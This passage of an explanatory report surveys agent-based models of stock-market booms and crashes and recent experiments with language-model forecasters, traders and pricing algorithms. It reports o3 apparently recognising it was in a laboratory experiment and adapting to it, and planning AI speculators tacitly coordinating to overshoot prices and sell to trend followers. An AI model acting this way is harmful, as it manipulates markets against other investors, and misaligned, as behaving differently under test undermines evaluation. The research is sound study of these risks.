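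## Why do models of learning investors produce booms and crashes?

In the minority game, a choice becomes less rewarding as more agents make it. In a stock market, the opposite can happen for a time through positive feedback, in which investors who expect a higher price buy shares and so push the price up.

The share's price should stay near its fundamental value, which is what the share is worth based only on its expected future payments. If a share pays $1 a year on average and money in the bank earns 10%, the share is worth $10 (leaving aside any reward for risk), because $10 in the bank also earns $1 a year. Investors called fundamentalists expect the price to return to this value, while trend followers expect recent price movements to continue. Economists have built many models in which investors switch between rules like these according to how well each has worked, and these models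 often produce booms and crashes.

### A stock market inside a computer

Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute began simulating a market of this kind in 1989. *Asset Pricing Under Endogenous Expectations in an Artificial Stock Market* (Arthur, Holland and colleagues, 1996) describes a version with 25 agents, who divide their money between a bond that pays fixed interest and a share whose dividend varies at random.

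Each agent has 100 forecasting rules. A rule might be that if the price has risen for three periods and isn't too high compared with the dividend, next period's price plus dividend will be 96% of this period's. The agent finds the rules whose conditions fit the current market, forecasts with the ones that have been most accurate, and decides how many shares it wants. The computer then sets the price so that the agents together want exactly as many shares as exist. From time to time, a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection, replaces each agent's worst rules with new ones made by altering or combining better ones.

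The outcome depended on how often the agents revised their rules. When the genetic algorithm revised them every 1,000 periods on average, prices stayed close to rational-expectations levels, and technical trading (trading on patterns in past prices) faded away. When it revised them every 250 periods, technical trading took hold and small bubbles and crashes appeared. About three times as many shares changed hands, and calm periods alternated with turbulent ones.

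Arthur and colleagues' explanation is that agents' forecasting rules can reinforce one another. Suppose a few agents have a rule that predicts a further rise after a rise. When the price goes up they buy, which pushes it higher and makes the rule look accurate. If agents revise their rules slowly, such rules are too rare to move the price much, and the agents with near-rational forecasts soon prove them wrong. In the market where agents revised faster, they never finished learning. When the researchers saved some successful agents and put them back much later, those agents did worse than average because the market had changed.

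The effects were smaller than the words "bubble" and "crash" suggest. The two price series look almost identical on a chart, and the researchers doubled the gap between them to make it easier to see. The agents also started with forecasts scattered around the rational ones, so the slow market began close to the rational outcome.

Part of the result came from a programming fault. Ehrentreich (2002), in *The Santa Fe Artificial Stock Market Re-Examined*, examined how the genetic algorithm randomly altered a rule's conditions. Most rules ignore most conditions. When the program altered an ignored condition, it made it active two times in three, and it switched active conditions to ignored at the same rate. Suppose 5 of every 100 conditions are active and the program alters 3% of all conditions. On average, it then activates 1.9 and removes 0.1. More frequent revision therefore added more technical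 conditions to the rules, whether or not they helped.

After Ehrentreich corrected this, the agents learned to ignore the technical conditions at either speed of revision. Prices were still more volatile and trading heavier when revision was fast, but technical trading no longer explained the difference. The correction also weakens Joshi, Parker and Bedau's *A Prisoner's Dilemma Causes Technical Trading*, which used the Santa Fe market to argue that technical rules pay each trader individually but leave everyone worse off. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) adds that new strategies appear in the Santa Fe market too quickly to be realistic, which matters because the result depends on speed. AI agents might revise their strategies faster than people do, but nobody has established how long one of the model's periods is in real time.

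### Two rules and a threshold

A market with 2,500 evolving rules is hard to analyse. *Heterogeneous beliefs and routes to chaos in a simple asset pricing model* (Brock and Hommes, 1998) reduces the problem to a handful of fixed rules and lets investors switch between them. The simplest version has two rules. The numbers below come from *Complex Evolutionary Systems in Behavioral Finance* (Hommes and Wagener, 2008).

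Fundamentalists expect the price to return to fundamental value next round, and they pay a cost *C* each round for the research to make that forecast. Trend followers pay nothing and expect the gap between price and fundamental value to be *g* times the last gap they saw. With *g* = 1.2 and a fundamental value of $10, a trend follower who last saw a price of $11 expects $11.20.

Let *x*ₜ be the price minus the fundamental value, *n* the share of investors who follow trends, and *R* what a dollar in the bank becomes after one round, here 1.1. The market clears when

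*R* *x*ₜ = *n* *g* *x*ₜ₋₁.

The right-hand side is the average forecast, since fundamentalists forecast a mispricing of zero. Investors discount it by *R* because they pay now for something they will get next round. Each round therefore multiplies the mispricing by *ng*/*R*. The mispricing grows only if *n* is greater than *R*/*g*, which is 1.1/1.2, or about 92%.

Investors choose between the rules in the same way that Galla and Farmer's players chose between moves, with an intensity of choice β. If fundamentalists earned *L* more than trend followers in the last round, before paying for research, then

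*n* = 1 / (1 + e^(β(*L* − *C*))).

When the price equals the fundamental value, both rules give the same forecast and earn the same, so *L* is zero and the rules differ only in cost. With a cost of $1, the odds are e^β to 1 in favour of trend following. When β exceeds ln 11, or about 2.4, the odds pass 11 to 1 and the share of trend followers passes 11/12. A small mispricing fades if β is below this threshold and grows if β is above it.

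For other costs, the threshold is ln 11 divided by *C*. If AI agents cut the cost of research from $1 to 10 cents, this market would become unstable only if β exceeded 24. But AI agents might react more sharply to small differences in profit, which would raise β. We can't tell from the model which effect would be larger.

### How a boom ends

Just above the threshold, the price still settles, but away from the fundamental value. For example, if investors buy one share for each dollar they expect to gain beyond the interest, the price at β = 3 settles at either $11.29 or $8.71. Hommes and Wagener find that these two resting points become unstable at a β of about 3.3, after which the price starts to cycle and then, as β rises further, moves chaotically.

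The table follows a boom with β = 4, starting after three rounds at $11. The second column gives the fundamentalists' lead in the previous round, before subtracting the $1 they paid for research.

| Round | Fundamentalists' lead | Trend followers | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.12 | 97% | $11.06 |
| 5 | $0.05 | 98% | $11.37 |
| 10 | $0.12 | 97% | $11.87 |
| 14 | $0.26 | 95% | $12.25 |
| 15 | $0.34 | 93% | $12.29 |
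| 16 | $0.49 | 89% | $12.22 |
| 17 | $0.82 | 67% | $11.62 |
| 18 | $2.27 | 1% | $10.01 |
| 19 | $4.71 | 0% | $10.00 |
| 20 | $0.02 | 98% | $10.00 |

Trend followers lose a little throughout the boom. A share bought at $11 pays $1 and has to rise to $11.10 to match the interest on $11, but even if every investor followed the trend, the price would reach only $11.09. While the mispricing is small, this loss is much less than the cost of research, so hardly anyone switches. As the mispricing grows, trend followers hold more shares and lose more on each one, so their loss grows roughly with the square of the mispricing. In round 16 they drop below 92% of the market and the price starts to fall. The fall is very profitable for fundamentalists, who have been betting on it, and within two rounds nearly everyone has joined them. By round 20 research no longer earns back its cost, investors have gone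 back to following trends, and a tiny disturbance in either direction can start the next boom or slump.

The market becomes less stable when investors switch strategies more readily. Almost nobody pays for research when the price is right, though research would keep it there, and everybody wants it at once when it becomes profitable. Yet investors with a high β are choosing better, judged by last round's profit. Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, finds similar instability in a market like the strawberry one, where farmers can either pay for a perfect forecast or use last year's price for free. The forecast is worth buying only when prices move, so farmers stop paying for it in calm years.

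Hommes and Wagener report that giving investors a longer memory destabilises the market in much the same way as a higher β does. Prices can also cycle when research is free. In another of their examples, fundamentalists with free research compete with optimists, who always expect a price above fundamental value, and pessimists, who always expect one below it. The price cycles when β is high. If β is infinite, it ends in a cycle of four rounds over which all three groups earn the same average profit.

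Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that speculators who ignore fundamentals would lose money and disappear. The three groups' equal profits contradict this, but an example with four rules and chaotic prices partly supports him. In that example, an investor who always used the fundamentalist rule would grow richer, while one who always followed trends would grow poorer. The trend rules survive because investors judge them by the last round alone. When Hommes and Wagener added a strategy that followed the latest winner but returned to fundamentals once the mispricing became large, the swings got somewhat smaller but didn't end.

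### Turbulence without dramatic news

Real share prices have two features that are hard to explain simply as reactions to news. One is fat tails: very large price changes are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution. The other is clustered volatility: large changes, up or down, tend to come close together.

Thomas Lux and Michele Marchesi showed in 1999 that switching could produce both. Their market contains fundamentalists, optimists who buy and pessimists who sell. Investors switch between optimism and pessimism in response to the price trend and the number of investors in each group. They also switch between these groups and the fundamentalists, and a bigger difference in profit makes them more likely to do so. News changes the fundamental value in normally distributed steps that don't cluster, so any clustering in price changes must come from the trading.

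When the price is near fundamental value, no group has much of an advantage, so the groups' sizes drift. Sometimes the drift leaves many optimists and pessimists in the market, and a small price movement then sets off a burst of large ones. Fundamentalists profit from the burst, so other investors join them and the market calms down. On average, the price still equals the fundamental value.

*Econophysics of Stock and Foreign Currency Exchange Markets* reports a tail exponent of 2.64 for the model, so a price change twice as large is only about six times rarer. Under a normal distribution, a change of six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one of three. The model's Hurst exponent, which measures how long turbulence persists, was 0.85. A value of 0.5 would mean no long memory.

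The model's clusters of volatility may be less persistent than this suggests, and may not last as long as those in real markets. *Price Drops, Fluctuations, and Correlation in a Multi-Agent Model of Stock Markets* reports a new simulation with the original parameters, in which the memory of past volatility faded exponentially. In real markets it generally fades much more slowly, following a power law.

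### Does money find the better strategy?

Investors in these models can change their minds in a single round, whereas Friedman's argument was about the gradual movement of wealth from bad strategies to good ones. *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) studies this movement by treating the money in a strategy like the population of a species. Its market has value investors (the fundamentalists), trend followers, and noise traders, who trade largely at random. Each group reinvests what it earns.

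The returns to value investing and trend following fall as investors put more money into them. At one mix, with noise traders holding about 43% of the wealth, value investors 34% and trend followers 23%, all three earn the same 2.05% a year. Buying and holding the share earns very nearly as much, 2%, so Scholl and colleagues loosely call this mix the efficient equilibrium. From most starting points wealth moves towards it on average, much as Friedman would have expected.

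Individual runs looked quite different. After 200 simulated years, the shares of wealth were often more than 20% away from the efficient mix, and large changes were still taking more than a century. Profits depend so heavily on luck that they reveal little about which strategy is better. The Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return divided by the standard deviation of its returns, is about 0.5 a year for the main US share index. To show with reasonable confidence (two standard deviations) that another strategy achieves 0.6, an investor would need about

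(2 / 0.1)² = 400 years

of returns. This limit applies equally to AI agents if they judge a strategy only by its yearly results. When Scholl and colleagues varied how strongly money followed profits, from a tenth of the normal rate to three times it, wealth approached its long-run pattern at roughly the same pace.

The drifting wealth also caused turbulence. In one 200-year run, the amounts held by the three groups explained 79% of the variation in volatility and 33% of the variation in mispricing. The most volatile periods came when value investors had suddenly lost money while trend followers were still rich. Scholl and colleagues call their model a toy. Its three strategies are fixed, so it can't show whether inventing new ones would calm or disturb the market. However, Jackson and Ladley (2016), in *Interaction and Profitability of Technical Trading Strategies*, found that trading on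 past prices sometimes reduced volatility in their simulated market, particularly when the traders bet against very recent movements.

### Can anyone test these models?

Many models reproduce fat tails and clustered volatility, so matching these patterns is weak evidence for any one model. Wagner, in *Volatility Cluster and Herding*, lists three mechanisms that could create the clusters: memory, a nonlinear link between the price and the agents' behaviour, and herding. Lux and Marchesi's model contains all three, so its success doesn't show which of them matters. Galla and Farmer's players produced similar bursts in random games that had no price. Stricter tests, such as whether a model matches how slowly volatility fades, can at least rule out some models.

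Economists' freedom to choose parameters makes the problem worse. There is only one way to be perfectly rational but any number of ways to fall short, a problem economists call the "wilderness of bounded rationality". In the two-rule market, an economist who chooses β can get a correct price, a wrong but steady price, or chaos. Brock and Hommes argue that competition between rules narrows the choice, since investors abandon rules that do badly. This helps, but economists still have to decide which rules compete and how quickly investors switch.

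An efficient market also produces unpredictable prices, because its traders have already exploited any profitable pattern. Hommes and Wagener tried to forecast returns in their chaotic four-rule market by finding similar patterns in its past. This worked well when the market followed its rules exactly, but a little random noise soon ruined the forecasts. A market with large bubbles can therefore look efficient to anyone who tests only whether its returns are predictable.

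The way around this is to test whether prices stay near fundamental value. In Brock and Hommes's framework, the efficient market is the special case in which everyone is a fundamentalist, so data can in principle reject it. Hommes and Wagener fitted a two-rule model to yearly figures for the S&P 500 index of US shares. They concluded that good news about the internet set off the boom of the late 1990s and that trend following may have strongly amplified it. But nobody observes fundamental value. An economist who thought investors' hopes for the internet in 1999 were reasonable could use a higher estimate, and much of the bubble would disappear.

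There is better evidence that people do switch. Hommes and Wagener cite studies showing that money flows into mutual funds that have recently done well and out of those that have done badly. New members of retirement plans at the fund company Vanguard put 58% of their savings into stocks in 1992, 74% in 2000, after a long rise in prices, and 54% in 2002, after the crash.

Laboratory experiments allow a closer look because the experimenter sets the fundamental value and so knows it exactly. In "learning-to-forecast" experiments, people predict a price and a computer trades on their predictions, which determines the price. Some of these markets settle and others keep oscillating. Mikhail Anufriev and Hommes found that a heuristic switching model could account for both. In this model, people switch between four simple forecasting rules, favouring whichever has recently been most accurate. The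 model is much more tightly constrained than the early simulations. Its fit shows that switching can explain the forecasts, but it doesn't show that each person was consciously changing rules.

Methods for estimating the parameters have also improved. Estimation is difficult because a large simulation may take a long time to run, and a researcher may need to try a huge number of settings. *Agent-Based Model Calibration using Machine Learning Surrogates* (2017) trains a fast substitute to predict the simulation's output from its settings, then uses the substitute to look for settings that match real data. *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models* (2026) combines such substitutes with search methods modelled on evolution and on swarms. *Bayesian Estimation of Economic Simulation Models using Neural Networks* (2019) instead estimates how probable each parameter value is given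 the data, which shows how much uncertainty remains. All three use Brock and Hommes's model as a test case.

*The fused asset flow model* (2026) gives an optimistic assessment of models with several kinds of investor, stating that they often forecast share, currency and housing markets well. A good forecast is stronger evidence for a model than a good fit to past data, because nobody can adjust the parameters after seeing the outcome. But even a model that forecasts prices well may be wrong about who is trading and why. Scholl and colleagues point out that few studies have checked this directly, since it requires records of who traded with whom, which most researchers can't get. AI investors are easier to study, because a researcher can show the same agent thousands of price histories and count how often it changes its forecasting rule.

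## Do language-model investors form bubbles?

The first studies of language models in experimental markets suggested that the models would keep prices stable. In 2025 Maria del Rio-Chanona, Marco Pangallo and Cars Hommes ran forecasting experiments with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models could distinguish markets where high forecasts raise the price from those where they lower it, but their behaviour varied little between agents. Henning and colleagues found in the same year that older models were less prone to bubbles than people, and Wang and colleagues reported that newer reasoning models based their decisions on an asset's fundamental value.

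Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) suspected that these markets were calm because their agents were too similar. In *Machine Spirits*, they recreated a 2008 experiment by Hommes and colleagues in which people had produced enormous bubbles. They ran it with 15 language models, first separately and then together.

### A market made of forecasts

Six advisers to pension funds forecast the price of a share over 50 periods. The share pays an average dividend of 3 guilders a period and money in the bank earns 5%, so the fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60. As in other learning-to-forecast experiments, a computer does the trading. It sets the price at

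*p*ₜ = (average forecast for period *t* + 1, plus 3) / 1.05.

Advisers know the dividend, the interest rate and all past prices, but not this formula, how many other advisers there are, or what the others forecast. An exact forecast earns 1,300 points, and a forecast that misses by 7 or more earns nothing.

The formula pulls the price gently towards 60. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is only 98.1. To hold the price at 100, advisers must on average expect 102 in the next period, so a bubble can survive only if they expect it to keep growing. If they all expect the gap above 60 to grow by exactly 5% a period, their forecasts keep coming true, so rational expectations allows a bubble this slow. Saxena and colleagues therefore tested whether prices rose faster than that.

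If five advisers keep forecasting 300 and the sixth keeps forecasting 60, the average forecast is 260, so the price is 263/1.05, or about 250. The sixth adviser is right about what the share is worth but misses the price by 190. The other five miss it by 50, and all six earn nothing.

The sixth adviser can do much better by forecasting 286 instead of 60. The average forecast then rises to about 298 and the price to 286, so the adviser's forecast is right and earns the full 1,300 points. But the switch also raises the price by 36, so an adviser rewarded only for accuracy ends up inflating the bubble.

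### Fifteen models on their own

In the first set of markets, all six advisers ran on the same model. Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble whenever the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods. The table shows results for humans and for nine of the 15 models. The average peak is calculated from all runs, but the last two columns include only runs with a bubble.

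| Advisers | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 of 6 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMO3-7B-Think | 17 of 17 | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0 of 6 | 95 | – | – |
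| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 6 | 66 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 of 6 | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 6 | 60 | – | – |

The software, rather than the agents' caution, limited the highest peaks. It rejected forecasts above 1,000, so the price could never pass 955. Advisers discovered the forecast limit only when they tried to exceed it.

Five models formed bubbles. Seven others, including GPT-4.1, GPT-4o Mini and Google's Gemma, never did. But at least 79% of their agents made detectably biased forecasts, so rational expectations doesn't describe them well. Only GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash kept the price at or very close to 60. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B came closest to the human results overall, though its bubbles grew faster and took longer to burst.

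Several of these comparisons, including the human one, rest on six runs each. The agents saw every past price and all their own forecasts, but only the reasoning behind their last two forecasts. This probably didn't matter much, because three representative models behaved in nearly the same way when the researchers changed that number to zero or four. The models' age matters more, since stronger ones have replaced all 15 at the frontier. The study also included none of Anthropic's models.

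### Clever enough to chase a curve

Saxena and colleagues explain the three groups by how capable a model is and how strongly it extends a trend. They measured capability with published test results in mathematics, science and coding. To measure trend extension, they gave every model the same price history, which ended 60.47, 63.49, 67.47, and asked for the price two periods later.

Repeating the latest rise of 3.98 twice gives a forecast of about 75. A forecaster who assumes that the rises will keep growing by the same amount would predict 78. The difference is small at first, but these forecasts set the price, so agents that predict larger rises make the price climb faster and then extrapolate from that faster climb.

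The weaker models tended to extend trends cautiously, so the formula's pull towards 60 was enough to prevent a bubble. Mid-level models could detect an accelerating price, and the bold ones projected the acceleration forward. The most capable models generally divided 3 by 0.05 and forecast 60. When all six advisers did this, the price was 60, so every forecast was correct, like the $5 forecast in the strawberry market.

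The best evidence comes from Qwen3-14B, because users can switch off its step-by-step reasoning without changing the model. Its agents formed bubbles in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of 40 with it off, so reasoning made the market less stable, at least for this model. When researchers kept reasoning off but told the agents to consider accelerating trends, bubbles formed in 52% of 40 runs.

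The pattern across models is less certain, and OpenAI's o3 doesn't fit it neatly. It was a strong reasoning model for its time, and only 22% of its agents made biased forecasts, yet it formed a bubble in all six runs. Only one of those bubbles grew demonstrably faster than a rational bubble would. o3 also seems to have recognised that it was in a laboratory experiment, since the word "laboratory" appears 311 times in its 1,800 explanations. Saxena and colleagues read these mentions as attempts to work out how to earn more in such an experiment, rather than to imitate human subjects.

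### One market, fifty histories

When they were alone, all but one of the models produced the same kind of result in every run. This changed when Saxena and colleagues put six different models into one market. On their own, Qwen3-14B and OLMO3-7B-Think had always formed bubbles, Gemma and a small version of DeepSeek's R1 had been biased but never formed bubbles, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini had stayed at or near 60.

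The researchers ran this market 50 times with nothing changed except the randomness in how the models generate text:

- In 15 runs, the price hardly moved and usually stayed close to 60.
- In nine, it moved noticeably without forming a bubble.
- In 15, a bubble formed and most of the movement came in the first 25 periods.
- In six, a fairly calm first half gave way to a bubble.
- In five, large swings continued through both halves.

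Bubbles appeared in 26 of 50 runs, although only two of the six models formed them when alone. The others must have raised their forecasts too, because the price went well above 650, and it could not have gone much past that if Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini had kept forecasting 60.

Making the models' text less random didn't remove the uncertainty, since 11 of 20 runs at the lowest setting tested still had bubbles. Late bubbles disappeared in the 37 runs at the two lower settings, so they might need an unusual forecast to set them off.

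The small size of the market probably contributed to the variety. With six advisers, one odd forecast moves the average by a sixth of its error. With thousands, independent errors would mostly cancel, so repeated runs might look much more alike, though not necessarily more stable. The result also depends on which models are present. Markets with five Qwen3-14B agents and one agent running another model formed a bubble every time.

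These markets show both settling and something that looks like churn, and we can't tell from them which would prevail in the long run. Fifty periods is long enough for a second or third bubble to form, but too short to show whether bubbles would keep returning after the agents had seen several burst.

### Who makes money in a bubble?

In the markets with five Qwen3-14B agents, Saxena and colleagues could watch how a single stronger model adapts. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini both began by forecasting 60. When this earned them nothing, they switched to following the trend, much as investors do in heuristic switching models. But they followed it in different ways, which had opposite effects on the market.

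| Sixth agent | Its points per period | Average points of the Qwen agents | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

Gemini 3 Flash soon began to base its forecasts on its predictions of the other advisers' forecasts. It earned more than the Qwen agents, and the bubbles rose and burst faster. GPT-5 Mini shifted gradually from combining fundamental value with the trend to ignoring fundamental value altogether. This slowed the bubbles, but GPT-5 Mini earned less than the Qwen agents.

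An owner choosing between the two models on past earnings would pick the one that made the swings sharper. Neither model forecast very well, though. A perfect forecaster would have earned 1,300 points a period, so even Gemini 3 Flash was far from having rational expectations about the other five.

Part of Gemini's advantage may have come from training data that described the experiment. Its explanations sometimes referred to the price formula, which the researchers had not given it. When they showed each model the instructions and asked for the source, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, GPT-4.1 and o3 could all name the 2008 paper. Qwen3-14B and the other small models showed no sign of recognizing it.

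Recall of the published experiment can't easily explain the bubbles, since the model that behaved most like people didn't recognise it. None of the models knew how high the human bubbles had gone. They mostly guessed between 100 and 300, when the true figure was near 1,000. Recall is harder to rule out as a cause of Gemini's profits. GPT-5 Mini also recognised the paper and did much worse, so recognition wasn't enough to earn high profits, but knowing the formula would still help an agent that used it. A market with newly invented rules would better test how well these models can predict their rivals' behaviour.

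### When the agents have to trade

Advisers in the forecasting market can't bet against a bubble, because they earn only by predicting the price, however absurd it is. In a market with real orders, an agent that thinks a share is overpriced can sell it, which should bring the price down.

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, tested a market of this kind with 14 models, adapting a classic experiment that Vernon Smith and colleagues published in 1988. In each market, 20 agents, all running on the same model, start with 100 units of cash and four shares each. Cash earns 5% a period. Each period, a share pays either 0.4 or 1.0 with equal odds, an average of 0.7, so its fundamental value is 0.7/0.05 = 14. Agents submit orders, and the computer picks the price at which the most shares trade. After 20 periods the experimenters buy back every share at a fixed price, which keeps the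 fundamental value constant throughout. Agents keep notes on their plans and what they have learned, and carry these notes from one period to the next.

On average across models, the price rose above 14 in the early periods and later fell back, but the models differed widely. The typical distance from 14 was 10.7 with Llama 3.1 70B and 0.2 with the newer Llama 3.3 70B. It was 7.0 with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. DeepSeek V3 priced the share almost perfectly. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026. The large differences between neighbouring versions suggest that results for one version are a poor guide to the next.

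GPT-4o Mini appears in both studies, with apparently opposite results. It formed no bubbles as a forecaster, but as a trader it produced some of the worst mispricing, with prices typically 10.3 away from the fundamental value of 14.

Different definitions of a bubble account for much of this. When Ouyang and Sui compared agents' reasoning in and out of bubbles, they counted any period with a price above the fundamental value of 14. Saxena and colleagues required three periods above five times fundamental value, or 70 in this market. In a market that met their standard, the price would typically differ from 14 by at least 21 over the 20 periods, about twice GPT-4o Mini's figure. In the forecasting market, GPT-4o Mini's price peaked at 95 on average, 58% above fundamental value, which is too low to count under the stricter definition. So GPT-4o Mini overpriced the share in both markets, but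 it didn't typically produce anything like Qwen3-14B's bubbles in either.

These results may also be compatible with the earlier finding that models are calmer than people. Ouyang and Sui found that many models form bubbles, but they had no human group playing by the same rules, so they couldn't test whether people would have formed bigger ones. The hope that language models in general would keep prices near fundamental value seems to have been wrong.

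### Why selling doesn't always stop a bubble

Ouyang and Sui also ran markets in which 12 agents used one model and 12 used another. In several pairings, mispricing was between the levels each model produced alone. Pairing GPT-4o Mini with DeepSeek V3, for example, led to much less mispricing than GPT-4o Mini produced alone. In other pairings, mispricing was about as large as with the more bubble-prone model alone.

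Sensible traders might fail to stop a bubble because the market's rules don't let agents borrow money or sell shares they don't own. Suppose 12 sensible agents value the share at 14, and the other 12 are optimists who expect its price to rise. The sensible agents own 48 shares, and the optimists have 1,200 units of cash, enough to buy all 48 at 25 each. After that sale, the sensible agents have nothing left to sell, so they can't push the price down any further and can only wait for it to fall. The optimists collect all the dividends and can spend them on higher bids.

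A sensible forecaster in the other experiment never runs out of influence this way, because its forecast always counts for a sixth of the average, but it also doesn't profit from being right about fundamental value. The trading market rewards agents for selling overpriced shares and holding cheap ones, and the final buyback gives them a date by which the price has to make sense. This probably makes trading markets easier to stabilise, at least while the sensible agents still have shares.

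The agents drive the price up because they expect higher returns after it has risen. After a 10% rise in the latest period, they forecast a return about 1.2 percentage points higher for the current period and 6.1 points higher over the longest horizon, ten periods further ahead. Their orders also followed their forecasts much more closely than human investors' trades tend to. People often fail to act on their beliefs because of inertia, fees or inattention, and this friction, which language-model agents have little of, may slow a bubble down.

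Many agents' notes described the share as overpriced. When the price was above 14, the notes more often described buying an overvalued share to resell it later. Another language model scored these notes. An agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the intentions in its notes did help predict its next order.

Ouyang and Sui also changed the agents' instructions. Prompts that encouraged momentum trading made bubbles bigger, while prompts that discouraged it and pointed the agents to fundamental value made them smaller. This is good evidence that the way agents reason affects the price. It is weaker evidence that prompting is a remedy for bubbles, because the fundamental value in this market is a known constant. Telling an agent to trust fundamental value helps much less when nobody knows that value. Every agent also received the same prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether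 a cautious agent could survive among incautious ones.

Extra reasoning doesn't seem to be a complete solution either. A 2026 study by Cartea and colleagues, which Ouyang and Sui cite, found that it made models less likely to speculate in a different bubble game but didn't stop them. Switching reasoning on had the opposite effect for Qwen3-14B as a forecaster.

### Speculators that plan ahead

Gemini 3 Flash made the bubbles in its markets sharper as a by-product of forecasting well, but it had no incentive to start one. In a market where agents earn money by trading, a speculator that understood trend followers could profit by deliberately starting a price trend for them to follow.

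Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this possibility in a working paper, which Knowledge at Wharton covered in October in *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026). Their agents are Q-learners, not language models, with an added planning module that lets them anticipate how a trade will change the conditions they face later.

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) simulates a market with three important groups: a few large speculators with inside knowledge of a share's value, trend followers, and arbitrageurs with limited means to correct a wrong price. Suppose, for example, that good news raises the value of a share from $100 to $105. The speculators buy more than the news justifies and push the price to $108. Trend followers see the rise and buy, pushing it to $112. The speculators then sell to them, and the price falls back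 to $105. After bad news, the speculators can do the reverse by driving the price too low.

One speculator may be too small to do this alone, and a group should find it hard to cooperate for two reasons. First, once the price reaches $112, each speculator would rather sell before the others do, so the plan tends to fail just before it becomes profitable. Second, the threat of punishment is weak. Speculators can agree, in effect, to trade aggressively against one another whenever they infer from the price that somebody has cheated. But if somebody cheats early and no large bubble forms, the cheater is difficult to punish.

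The planning agents overcame both problems without communicating. They learned rules that tied their trades to price movements, which Dou calls "compounded price-trigger rules". *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) shows the typical result. Fundamental value rises, the price overshoots it, and speculators buy heavily on the way up and then sell. Q-learners without the planning module did not produce this pattern.

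The main condition is strong trend following. If few investors buy because the price has risen, the speculators have nobody to sell to at $112. The arbitrageurs must also have limited money, since otherwise they would sell as soon as the price passed $105. How far the result applies to a real market therefore depends on how many of its investors follow trends and how much money is betting against them. We can't learn either from the simulation.

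Goldstein argues that results from experiments with AI agents should carry over to real markets better than those from experiments with people, because the agents can't distinguish a laboratory from a real market. This is reasonable for a Q-learner, which has no way to tell the two apart. But the argument doesn't extend to several of the language models in *Machine Spirits*, which could name the paper their experiment came from.

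It is also unclear whether language models would discover such a scheme. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (April 2026) put them in prediction markets, where traders bet on an outcome, and told them to maximise their payoff over the current and all future rounds. The models failed to plan ahead, though this may not hold for newer models.

However, a market could contain one kind of agent that follows trends and another that exploits it. Qwen3-14B and other language models follow trends strongly enough to create bubbles on their own, and the planning Q-learners have learned to exploit trend-following investors. Neither research group tested a market that contained both kinds of agent.

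## Do AI sellers keep prices high or undercut one another into bankruptcy?

The speculators in Dou's simulated market learned to cooperate without communicating. Shops that reset their prices every day could do the same, but they also have a constant incentive to take each other's customers. Researchers have simulated automated sellers since the 1990s, with varying results. Some sellers settle on prices far above cost, while others' prices move in cycles. In a 2026 experiment, most sellers running on two of the three models tested went bankrupt.

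### Two shops and three outcomes

Suppose two shops sell the same phone charger, which costs each of them $1. Every day 100 customers are willing to pay up to $3 for one, and the shops set prices in ten-cent steps. All the customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match.

The shops could settle on a price close to cost. If both charge $1.10, each sells 50 chargers and earns $5 a day. Cutting the price to $1.00 would leave no profit, and raising it would drive away every customer, so neither shop changes its price.

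The two shops could also settle at $3 and earn $100 a day each, under the same kind of threat that supported the cartel at the start of the report. A shop that cut its price to $2.90 would sell to everyone and earn $190 that day, but it would earn $95 less than before on every later day if its rival charged $1.10 from then on. If the threat works, neither shop has to carry it out, so an outsider would see only two shops charging $3.

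Now suppose half the customers never compare prices, and each shop always gets 25 of them. The shops take turns changing their prices, and each picks the price that would earn it the most given the rival's current price. They start at $3 and undercut each other ten cents at a time. A shop that cuts to $1.70 serves 75 customers and earns $52.50. Its rival would earn $45 by cutting again to $1.60, but $50 by returning to $3 and serving only its 25 loyal customers. So the rival returns to $3, the other shop raises its price to $2.90, and they start undercutting each other again.

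This is an Edgeworth cycle, named after Francis Edgeworth, who described such price movements in 1897 for sellers with limited capacity. The price averages $2.35 over the cycle, which is better for customers than the cartel's $3 but much worse than $1.10.

Jeffrey Kephart, Amy Greenwald and colleagues at IBM found these cycles in simulated pricing software around 2000. In their simulations, some buyers picked a seller at random and others searched for the cheapest. Programs that always chose the most profitable reply to their rivals' current prices produced repeated price wars, in which prices fell gradually and then suddenly jumped back up. A cruder program, which kept moving its price in the same direction while profit rose and reversed direction when profit fell, earned more for its owners. Groups of these programs kept prices high without any information about their rivals, but any one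 of them could have earned more by switching to the first strategy. In related work, Gerald Tesauro and Kephart found that Q-learners, which took later profits into account, undercut each other less.

### Sellers that learn to retaliate

Most later research builds on a 2020 study by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello. Two Q-learners sold slightly different products, so a cheaper rival could take some of a seller's customers but not all. Each unit cost 1 to make. The Nash price for a single round was about 1.47, and a monopolist owning both products would have charged about 1.92. With 100 potential buyers, each seller would earn about 22 a round at the Nash price and 34 at the monopoly price.

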